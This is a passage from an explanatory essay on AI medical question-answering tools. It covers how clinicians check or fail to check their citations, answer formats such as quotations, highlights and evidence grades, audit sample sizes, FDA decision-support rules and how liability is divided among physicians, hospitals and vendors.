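| Choosing the right answer whenever either the physician or the AI had it | 692 | 94.0% |

The first two rows are observed results, and the others are calculated from the published counts. Better answers alone could explain the whole gain, since the physicians would have gained even more by copying them. The physicians rejected wrong advice 31 times when their own answer was right, but also rejected correct advice 61 times when their own answer was wrong.

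This doesn't mean clinicians should copy the tool's answers. The questions came from examinations, and the researchers left out those for which the system had not found enough evidence, so the tool could be much less accurate in practice. Some errors are also far more harmful than others, so a clinician who rejects the dangerous ones may do more good than the average score reflects. In the last row, perfect discernment yields 48 more right answers than copying.

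Physicians in an earlier trial had even more trouble benefiting from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes this 2024 trial of 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Many physicians evidently failed to use good advice, and anything that made them more suspicious in general would have made this worse.

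However, people using a language model can do better than the model itself. In the randomized trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either unaided students or the model alone. The students must have added something, perhaps by spotting errors. But the trial tested help from a language model in general, so the result can't be credited to sources.

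### The missing experiment

No published trial with clinicians appears to have randomly varied both the correctness of the answers and the quality of their sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that much of the research on showing sources uses general-knowledge or fact-checking questions, where readers have little at stake. Chanda and colleagues propose showing correct and wrong medical answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources.

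Such a trial would need many wrong answers. If sources lowered the share of wrong answers that clinicians accept from 65% to 50%, researchers would need about 170 judgments of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. They would need more if each person's judgments tended to resemble one another. The dermatology system was wrong in one case out of eight, so at that rate each group would have to judge about 1,360 answers to get 170 wrong ones. If half the answers were wrong, each group would have to judge only 340.

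That is a good reason to plant errors, but people who meet a wrong answer every other time may become more suspicious than users of a good tool would. A company could avoid this by randomly hiding the citations on some of its real answers and having experts grade a sample afterwards. With millions of questions a month, it would soon have enough wrong answers. It would still have to ask the clinicians whether they followed the answers, because its logs don't show that.

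## Answer formats that make checking quicker

Clinicians spend about two minutes on a question, but a cursory check of eight cited papers takes about ten. A better answer format could shorten each check. Designers have tried several formats, and the table shows which parts of verification each one speeds up.

| Format | What it shortens | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a whole paper | Confirming that the source exists | Everything else, starting with finding the claim |
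| Link to the exact passage | Finding the claim | Limits stated elsewhere in the paper, soundness, fit to the patient, omitted evidence |
| Quotation beside the statement | Finding the claim and comparing it with the answer | The same, with less of the surrounding text in view |
| Highlighted source text | Finding the relevant words in a long passage | Anything outside the highlights |
| Label for the strength of evidence | A first judgment of whether the source is sound | Whether the answer reports the source correctly, fit to the patient, omitted evidence |
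| Automatic support checker | Deciding which statements to check | Soundness, fit to the patient, omitted evidence |

Suppose a reader needs 20 seconds to read a short quotation and compare it with the statement. Checking eight statements then takes 2 minutes 40 seconds, not much more than clinicians already spend. With passage links, opening each source adds perhaps 15 seconds, for a total of 4 minutes 40 seconds. In the earlier cost-benefit example, cutting a check from three minutes to 20 seconds lowers the loss needed to justify it from two hours to about 13 minutes, provided the quicker check finds as many errors.

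### Links from an answer to its data

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea on basketball statistics in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*. They had a language model write the name of a table cell wherever a number belonged, and software then filled in the number. Readers could hover over a number to see which cell it came from.

In the study, 60 people checked summaries of games against the statistics. Some summaries contained a planted error, a number that differed from the true one by no more than two. People took 1.98 minutes per summary with the links, about 20% less than the 2.50 minutes they took without them. With the links, they were no better or worse at finding errors, but felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier.

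That saves time without reducing accuracy, but the links cover only the figures. The model could write that a player's 30 points were his best of the season, with a correct link to the 30, even if the table contains nothing about the rest of the season. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call such text "verifiable but incorrect". Medical answers also depend much more on wording than on figures, and a sentence in a guideline rarely settles a question as completely as a table cell does.

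### Passages and quotations

Software can guarantee that a quotation is genuine by comparing it with the source character by character. But Zhang and colleagues found that a genuine quotation often supports only part of the statement. One model they tested recommended two statins for high-risk patients and gave doses for both, but its quotation named only the drugs. A reader can spot the missing doses in 20 seconds by looking for what the quotation lacks, but will miss them if they only look for matching words, because both drug names are there.

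The software in that test also accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle, and the omitted words could include a condition. Quotations fully supported long claims less often than short ones, so answers would probably be easier to check if tools put one claim in each sentence.

No published study appears to have timed clinicians as they checked the same answers in different formats. The closest study with clinicians compared two whole systems. The review *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care* reports that Carl and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized study of UroBot, a urology tool built on GPT-4o, against ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues say UroBot's citations point to sections of guidelines. UroBot scored 84% for verifiability, compared with 35% for ChatGPT, and physicians trusted it more. But it also scored 73% for correctness, compared with 50%, so physicians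 may have trusted it more because its answers were better.

### Highlighting

Highlighting can make people check answers faster but less accurately. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a language model marked the key facts in a question and the matching facts in its answer. The researchers gave 63 students arithmetic and reading problems with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. The students had up to two minutes to judge each answer. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

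| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45% | 28% |

The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, which measures discernment, shrank from 51 points to 39. The published spread of scores suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the rise in accepted wrong answers but could explain the rise in accepted correct ones.

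A highlight shows that the answer mentions a fact, but not whether it uses the fact correctly. For example, a model can pick out the right two numbers and then add them when it should subtract.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that real systems are right far more often than half the time, so highlights could still improve users' judgments on average. Based on their figures, this would hold if fewer than about 25% of answers were wrong. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, users with highlights would reject about 147 correct answers instead of 201, but accept 23 wrong ones instead of 14. The highlights would then do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer were more than about six times as bad as rejecting a correct one, as it often is in medicine.

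These students checked answers against facts in the question rather than against medical papers, so the effect may be a different size for clinicians.

### EvidenceGrade and GRADE

Labels for the strength of evidence are meant to help readers judge whether a study is any good, which none of the other formats does. Such labels are new in AI tools. In *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care*, Kell, Roberts and colleagues (2024) reviewed 79 studies published up to February 2023 and found no system that indicated how far readers could rely on its answers or sources.

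OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade on 10 July. The company says the feature grades the published evidence behind every answer and builds on GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* (2017) calls GRADE the most widely adopted tool for grading the quality of evidence.

Under GRADE, a panel first chooses the outcomes that matter, such as death or a heart attack. It then rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies are at risk of bias, have inconsistent or imprecise results, or address a somewhat different question, or if unfavourable studies seem to have gone unpublished.

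EvidenceGrade produces a letter grade within moments. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder, described the process in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The system first checks whether the question is suitable for grading, then scores all the papers it has retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance. A model trained for the purpose assesses the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they apply to the question.

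| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | Randomized trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-conducted prospective cohorts or registries, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable study designs with notable limitations, such as small samples or observational evidence about a treatment |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
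| D | Case reports, preclinical data or reasoning from mechanisms |
| U | The system could not assign a grade |

EvidenceGrade's letters don't correspond to GRADE's levels. Observational evidence about a treatment can earn a B, which the company describes as moderate, although GRADE would usually rate it low. A guideline with a strong recommendation can earn an A, but panels sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence. Mount Sinai's library guide, *Evidence Grades*, warns that the same letter can mean different things in different schemes. A D from the US Preventive Services Task Force means that it advises against a service, while a D from EvidenceGrade means that there is hardly any evidence.

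A larger difference is that GRADE rates each outcome separately. This takes a long time, according to the GRADE Working Group's US blog (2026), because the standard tool for assessing bias in trials has five parts, and reviewers have to repeat four of them for every result. Ten trials with three outcomes therefore require 130 judgments.

iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, a blog post from the maker of a competing tool, lists difficulties that it says OpenEvidence itself acknowledges. The search may miss relevant studies, especially negative ones. Several papers about the same patients can look like independent confirmation, and an answer may count a trial twice if it cites both the trial and a review that includes it. OpenEvidence calls the feature a "starting point" and a complement to formal reviews.

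### When the system that wrote the answer grades its sources

No independent test of EvidenceGrade appears to have been published by early December 2026. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* covers studies only up to January.

iatroX's *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* suggests comparing the grades, outcome by outcome, with those of trained GRADE reviewers and with existing Cochrane reviews. That would be a good start, though a test with clinicians would also have to measure whether the letters lead to better decisions.

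Until then, a reader can take a grade as the vendor's estimate of what kind of studies its search found. This estimate is useful and partly checkable, since a reader can usually tell from an abstract whether a trial was randomized. The system grades only the studies it retrieved, so the grade can't reveal a trial that the search missed. An answer could also misread an excellent trial and still get an A, because the grade doesn't measure whether the answer reports the studies correctly. OpenEvidence describes the feature as "Grading the Evidence, Not the Answers".

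Low grades probably deserve more trust than high ones, because a company has little to gain from marking down its own product. But self-grading isn't always biased. Zhang and colleagues used one of the fourteen models they were testing as the grader, and when they tried two other models as graders, they saw no sign that the first had favoured its own answers.

A high grade also doesn't rule out flaws in the underlying studies. A systematic review can earn an A even if it includes a flawed trial, as two of the reviews behind the AskTrip answer on knee osteoarthritis did.

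### Nicotine replacement in 20 seconds

Suppose a tool answers "yes" to the question about the man who had a heart attack two days ago, and beside the answer it quotes Berndt and colleagues as saying that nicotine replacement is safe for cardiac patients. A clinician can confirm in 20 seconds that the source is about the right treatment and the right kind of patient. With the same check, the clinician would catch the mistaken reference to a paper about mothers.

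But the quotation doesn't show that the trial excluded unstable patients or that the paper reports no results. An equally exact quotation of the British label's rule for unstable hospital patients would draw attention to the decisive question of whether that rule applied to the man. A clinician who knew his condition could answer it within the same 20 seconds.

An exact quotation can also be selective. The Swedish and British labels disagree about using the patch after a recent heart attack, so readers could make opposite decisions depending on which label a tool quotes.

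If the answer had a letter grade instead of the quotation, the grade could expose a weakness that the quotation hides, because a trial plan without results should score poorly under the company's definitions. An answer based on the hospital records that Pack and colleagues studied would presumably get a B. The clinician could read that grade at a glance, but would still have to open the source to learn whether those patients resembled this one.

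The letter grade might also describe the wrong outcome. There is strong evidence that nicotine replacement helps people stop smoking, and weaker evidence that it is safe in the first days after a heart attack. The clinician is asking about safety, but a single grade for the whole answer could mainly reflect the trials on quitting.

### Programs that flag unsupported statements

An automatic support checker compares each statement with its source and flags any that the source doesn't support. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested a panel of five older models on summaries of cancer research. The panel's verdicts agreed with those of human experts at a kappa of 0.67, while the experts agreed with one another at only 0.43.

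This is encouraging, but the 0.67 comes from the voting rule that agreed best with the experts. The researchers also counted statements as right when experts called them partly right, so the result provides little information about partial support, the most common problem in the test of quotations. Some of the researchers work for the drug company Pfizer or for Digital Science, a research technology company.

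A flagged statement isn't necessarily false. The panel found that about 41% of the facts in summaries written by people were missing from the original abstracts. Stenzl and colleagues think the writers added background to help lay readers.

Checkers also seem to be weakest where readers most need help. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tested eight models on nine kinds of citation error and found that the models' mistakes were concentrated in the kinds that require understanding meaning. Letting the models reason for longer helped most with these.

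How useful a flag is depends heavily on how common the problem is. If a share *π* of items are faulty, and a checker flags a share *D* of the faulty ones and a share *F* of the good ones, then

share of flags that are right = *πD* / (*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

*HALLMARK* (2026) tested programs that look for invented references. If 2% of references are invented, only about one in six flags (16.3%) from the best independently developed checker would be right. Some checkers caught at least 97% of the invented references but also flagged over 40% of the real ones, so only about 4% of their flags would be right. Many models also flagged recent papers because they didn't recognize them. Readers who keep seeing false alarms will probably start to ignore the flags.

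Flags for unsupported statements should do better, because unsupported statements are more common. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 statements are unsupported, and a checker flags 80 of these and 45 of the 900 supported ones. Then 64% of its flags are right, and a reader who checks only the flagged statements has 125 to check instead of 1,000. That reader would miss the 20 unsupported statements that weren't flagged, which are 2.3% of the 875 unflagged statements.

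On these invented figures, a reader who takes a missing flag as a sign that the source supports the statement is usually right. But it is dangerous to take it as approval of the advice, because an unflagged statement may accurately report a bad trial, or a good trial of patients quite unlike the one being treated.

### Easier checks and stronger cues

The main objection to all these formats is that they may also make an answer more convincing to people who don't check it properly. The highlighting experiment is the clearest evidence for this. The basketball study weakly supports it, since the links raised confidence but not the number of errors found. In the dermatology experiment, too, physicians often gave up correct answers when a highlighted passage seemed to support the AI.

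Two other studies suggest that a format's effect depends on what it displays. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits an answer into separate claims and matches each with evidence from the source papers. The tool marks unsupported claims and shows points in the papers that the answer leaves out. In an experiment, 26 NASA researchers and engineers edited AI-written text, once with this tool and once with ordinary links to source passages. Their trust in the AI averaged 3.68 out of 7 with the tool and 4.22 with the links.

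Lower trust did not change how much participants edited the AI's text. On a scale where 1 means leaving the text unaltered, they scored 0.75 with the tool and 0.73 with the links, a difference that could easily be chance. People who didn't check would get the same score as people who checked and found nothing to correct. The experiment also didn't measure how many errors participants caught, so they may have become warier without getting better at spotting errors.

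In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit. Their tool shows excerpts that support a claim alongside excerpts that contradict it, drawn from all the answer's sources. When an excerpt relies on an older paper, the reader can open the relevant part of that paper in the same view. For the nicotine question, a reader could go from Berndt and colleagues' safety claim to the systematic review it relies on.

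Fifteen students, five of them in medicine, spent ten minutes reviewing one claim with this tool and ten minutes reviewing another with a chatbot that answered questions about the papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.00 with this tool and 2.87 with the chatbot. The grades for factual correctness were 4.13 and 3.07. Because the time was fixed, the study doesn't show whether the tool lets people finish sooner. The claims concerned recommendation algorithms and ChatGPT, and ten minutes is far more than most clinicians have.

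The formats that made people more cautious or better informed showed where evidence was missing or contradicted the answer, while the highlights that misled people marked only text that matched it. This difference is a plausible explanation for the results, because a reader who sees only matches is given no reason to doubt the answer, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

Companies may be reluctant to adopt such warnings. The NASA participants rated the more informative tool less usable than the ordinary links (4.48 versus 5.05), so a company that chose its format by user ratings would probably have kept the links.

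## Who checks when the reader does not

Citations can protect readers who never open them if somebody else does. This is the strongest defence of references that few people click, because it doesn't require every reader to have time or skill. The argument has four steps:

1. Many people read the same text.
2. A few of them check it against its sources.
3. Those who find an error correct it or report it.
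4. Everyone who reads the text later benefits.

If each reader independently has a chance *r* of finding and reporting a particular error, the chance that at least one of *N* readers does so is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

Wikipedia's readers click a reference in about 0.29% of page views. Suppose that one click in 20 leads to the correction of a given error. Then *r*, the chance that a page view leads to a correction, is 0.0145%. The chance that someone has corrected the error is 77% after 10,000 page views but 0.7% after 50, so readers' checks protect obscure articles much less. They are also less effective against errors that only an expert would recognize, since thousands of readers may not notice that a trial has been misinterpreted.

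An edited medical reference depends less on its readers to check it, because editors check the text before publication. A clinician who spots a mistake can write to the editors, and one correction reaches everyone who reads the entry afterwards.

### Answers with a single reader

A cited answer usually has one reader, so the chance that someone reports an error in it is just *r*. Even if clinicians reported 5% of wrong answers, far more than in the Wikipedia example, 95% would go unreported.

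Reporting an error in an AI answer also achieves less than reporting one in an article, because the next clinician with the same question gets a newly written answer, which may repeat the mistake in other words or make a different one. A clinician can take some reassurance from a lack of complaints about an article that 100,000 people have read, but not about an answer written ten seconds ago, which no one else has checked.

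Some error reports help other users, because many answers draw on the same sources. A complaint about AskTrip's knee osteoarthritis answer led Trip to plan changes that could improve many later answers. But that complaint came from a researcher who had reanalysed the flawed trial himself, and few errors will reach a reader who already knows about them.

Vendors could get back some of the advantages of a public text by storing answers to common questions, having editors check them and showing everyone the same version. This would work best for routine questions, because questions about unusual patients would still need new answers.

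### How many answers an audit needs

The usual reply is that vendors can store all their answers, so an auditor can check a sample later. If a share *p* of answers are wrong and the auditor recognizes every wrong one, a random sample of *n* answers has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer when

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small error rates this is roughly 3/*p*. The last column of the table uses the earlier estimate of 40 minutes to check each answer, based on eight papers at five minutes each.

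| Share of answers that are wrong | Answers to audit | Answers to audit if the auditor misses half the errors | Hours of work for the smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 39 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 1,997 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 | 19,971 |

The number of answers an auditor needs to check hardly depends on how many the tool gives. Truveta's *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool* (2026), a blog post from a health data company, cites OpenEvidence's figure of nearly 27 million consultations in April 2026. An auditor could detect a 1% error rate in that month by checking 299 answers, about one in every 90,000.

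Detecting an error is easier than measuring how common errors are. An auditor must check about 1,500 answers to estimate an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point. For an 80% chance of noticing that a software update has raised the rate from 1% to 2%, the auditor must check about 2,300 answers each from before and after the update.

A clean result can also reassure people too much. If an auditor finds no errors in 300 answers, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At 27 million consultations a month, that would mean 270,000 wrong answers a month. A low average can also hide a high error rate in one specialty. Testing each of 30 specialties for a 1% error rate would take nearly 9,000 answers.

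An audit comes too late for patients already treated using the sampled answers. It helps later patients only if the vendor finds the cause of the errors and fixes it. But a vendor that stores its answers can also find users who received similar errors and warn them, which an encyclopedia's publisher can't do.

Citations make auditing less work because the auditor doesn't have to search for the source. They can therefore be useful even if no clinician clicks on them, as long as somebody does the audit.

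### The American rule on independent review

American law relies on the professional who uses the software to do the checking. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions has not counted as a medical device. Its makers don't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the rule, lists four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

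1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records, studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations.

The fourth condition matters most for citations. The statute requires that the software be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations that such software presents", so that the professional does not "rely primarily on any of such recommendations" when making a decision about an individual patient. This condition therefore depends on what the maker intends rather than on what users do. After a comment period, the government can withdraw the exemption from a particular kind of software if it is reasonably likely to cause serious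 harm to health.

The FDA uses nonbinding guidance to tell companies how it reads the statute. In the 2022 version, the FDA treated urgency as part of the third criterion. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, software qualified only if its maker did not intend it for time-critical decisions. The FDA reasoned that software that is highly automated or meant for urgent decisions is more likely to replace a professional's judgment than to support it.

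The agency revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the January revision came without public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The FDA moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. It now holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails that criterion because a professional probably won't have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Such software is still a device, but the agency's reason now matches the premise about time in the argument for citations.

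The FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, to use one of its own examples. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it is a device. An FDA official added at a public briefing in March that not every prediction about the next 24 hours fails the test (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

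This approach depends on a tool's intended use, so it is hard to apply to a tool that answers any question. A clinician can use the same search box to ask about next year's screening and about a man who is threatening to leave the hospital within the hour.

The FDA also warns that automation bias can make professionals miss something because the software didn't prompt them, and that the bias gets worse when there is no time to consider other information. The agency cites a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference for this. Newer medical evidence suggests that excluding urgent decisions is not enough. In the *NEJM AI* trial, physicians given flawed advice scored lower even though they had 12.5 minutes per case.

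### The rule and the five premises

Each premise of the argument for citations has a counterpart in the FDA's guidance, except the premise that readers open the sources.

| Premise | What the FDA looks for | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The sources support the answer | Identified sources, and a plain description of how the developer built and validated the software | Real sources often support only part of a claim |
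| The reader has time | A use that is not time-critical | Clinicians spend about two minutes on a question, and a cursory check of eight papers takes ten |
| The reader opens the sources | Nothing | The public rarely does, and vendors have published no figures for clinicians |
| The reader can judge them | A user with enough training to understand the guidelines or assess the studies | Most doctors misread basic statistics in tests |
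| Checking leads the reader to reject wrong answers | Attention to automation bias, and usability tests in some cases | Sources help some readers and mislead others |

The FDA gives the example of software that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. To qualify, the software has to identify the full study reports and summarize the strength of each study. The FDA then assumes that the professional has "sufficient time and training to assess the clinical studies". That assumption is often false for a busy clinician reading an answer that cites eight papers.

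The FDA could ask companies to test the assumption with planted errors. But at the March briefing, an official said the agency had no specific advice on which usability tests would show that software meets the fourth criterion. The official also said software built on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review.

The best argument for the rule is that its fourth criterion is meant to separate reference material from machines that make decisions, not to claim that users check sources. Textbooks don't need FDA clearance, and nobody asks whether doctors check their footnotes. On this view, stricter rules would delay useful tools. But a textbook has editors and many readers who see the same page, while a cited answer can also be exempt from device regulation without having either.

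According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. This suggests that the cited-answer tools clinicians use have not gone through FDA review as devices. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

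Such monitoring would resemble the audits described above, but it would presumably cover only devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency to exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a device from the new framework. A tool that qualifies for the exemption because clinicians can review its sources would then not be subject to the monitoring that could show whether clinicians review them.

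### The medical boards' position

State medical boards license and discipline American physicians. In April 2024, their association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted a policy on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under the policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any resulting harm. Payne (2024) reports in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* that this applies even if the hospital supplied the tool.

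A physician who follows an AI recommendation must be ready to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the recommendation should also record why. The federation accepts that some systems are too complex to explain step by step, but still expects a reasonable interpretation of how the system reached its output.

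The policy doesn't require doctors to open every source. A doctor who knows the treatment well could give a good rationale without opening any of them. But on questions outside the doctor's field, the only available rationale may be that the answer looked reasonable and cited a good journal.

Boards have no authority over software companies, so they have a practical reason to focus on physicians. The FSMB has since announced a workgroup to reassess the 2024 policy, with particular attention to AI that works with little or no physician supervision.

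### Who should answer for an unchecked answer

Holding physicians responsible is fair only if they have a reasonable chance of catching the errors. Ashoo contrasts the FSMB's policy with a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. About 13% of the clinicians found none, and they did no better when the stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated and experienced doctors might do better, but clinician review is a weak safeguard at that detection rate.

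There are still good reasons to hold physicians responsible. Only they have examined the patient and can decide not to act on the answer. They can also choose which answers to check. If they bore no responsibility, they would have less reason to spend three minutes checking a source when a mistake could kill someone.

The physician's defence is that nobody can check everything. If checking would take an hour a day and no time is set aside for it, a professional duty to check mostly determines who gets blamed afterwards. It may even make care worse if doctors respond by avoiding a tool that is usually right.

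Hospitals choose tools, write contracts and decide how many patients a doctor sees in a day. In its policy, the FSMB asks those who select AI tools to educate physicians about them, give access to performance reports and regularly review how well the tools work. A hospital that buys a tool but leaves clinicians no time to check its answers is partly responsible when they don't. The hospital can respond that clinicians can sign up for free tools such as OpenEvidence themselves, and that it can't easily supervise software it didn't buy.

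Vendors can usually find a repeated error with the least work. Suppose the same misreading of a guideline reaches 1,000 clinicians. If each spends three minutes checking, that takes 50 hours in total, while a reviewer at the company could find it in 40 minutes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have made a similar argument to the FDA. The groups want developers to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because, they argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate them.

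The vendor's defence is that it has never seen the patient and can't know whether the clinician left out a kidney problem when typing the question. If it had to pay for every bad outcome, it might add so many warnings that its answers became useless.

These arguments support dividing responsibility according to what each party can check. The vendor can check whether the sources support the answer and whether the answer includes their limitations. The hospital can check whether the tool performs well enough for its intended use and whether staff have time to use it properly. The physician can check whether the advice suits the patient. In October 2026 the American Medical Association, a physicians' organization, proposed a similar framework that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in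 liability for clinical AI*).

Some errors would not be clearly the vendor's or the clinician's fault. Suppose that a tool recommends nicotine patches after a heart attack without mentioning that the cited trial excluded unstable patients, and the clinician gives one to an unstable patient. The clinician knew the patient was unstable but not that it mattered. Under the FSMB's policy, the clinician is responsible for the decision. A fairer arrangement would put much of the responsibility on the vendor, because its tool left out an exclusion stated in the document it cited.

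### Independent audits and access to logs

No standing, independent audit of clinical AI answers appears to exist. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the pediatrician Joel Selanikio says there is no framework for continually comparing the medical tools with general models and with one another. Instead, there are separate studies, several of which are disputed.

One dispute concerns the comparison by Vishwanath and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 with newer models and an added test. In that test, 12 physicians judged answers to 100 questions based on real queries, without knowing which system had written each answer. The general models again did better. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had earlier asked for access to its software to build a competing product. Eric Oermann,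 one of the researchers, stands by the study and says they disclosed their interests as required. UpToDate objected that outsiders could not reproduce the sample, and the researchers had released only some of the questions.

Independence is also a problem in studies more favourable to OpenEvidence, since the company was involved in both Feng and colleagues' evaluation and the *JAMA* study. Readers have reason to distrust such tests, and vendors distrust tests run by possible competitors. An auditor whom neither vendors nor their competitors pay or employ would avoid both problems.

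Outsiders can already test a tool by sending it their own questions, as Lotan and colleagues did with 150 prompts. That is enough to check whether references exist. But invented questions may be clearer than real ones, and the answers don't show what clinicians did next. For a proper audit, the auditor would need a random sample from the vendor's logs with these items for each answer:

- The question as the clinician typed it, with any earlier questions in the same conversation.
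- The answer and citations as the clinician saw them.
- The passages that the search found, including those the model did not cite.
- The date and the versions of the model and document collection.
- Which sources the clinician opened, and for how long.
- Any complaint or correction.

The retrieved passages would help the auditor tell a failed search from a misreading. With the version records, the auditor could compare error rates before and after an update. The records of which sources clinicians opened would supply the figures that vendors have not published, and the auditor could see whether clinicians check wrong answers more often than right ones.

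The auditor, not the vendor, would have to draw the sample, because the calculations above hold only for random samples. The auditor would also need the right to publish unfavourable results. Questions can contain details that identify a patient, so reviewers might have to work inside the company's systems or use copies with those details removed.

The FSMB wants developers to design tools that medical boards can audit. A board would examine the records to decide whether a physician who relied on a tool had departed from the standard of care. The same records could also show how often the tool itself was wrong, if the board looked at a random sample instead of only at cases that had led to a complaint.

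Even full access to a vendor's logs would not show whether an answer suited the patient, because the clinician may have typed only one line about a complicated case. A hospital could check this by comparing a sample of its clinicians' questions and the tool's answers with the patients' charts. It would need the vendor's logs, which it could require in the purchase contract.
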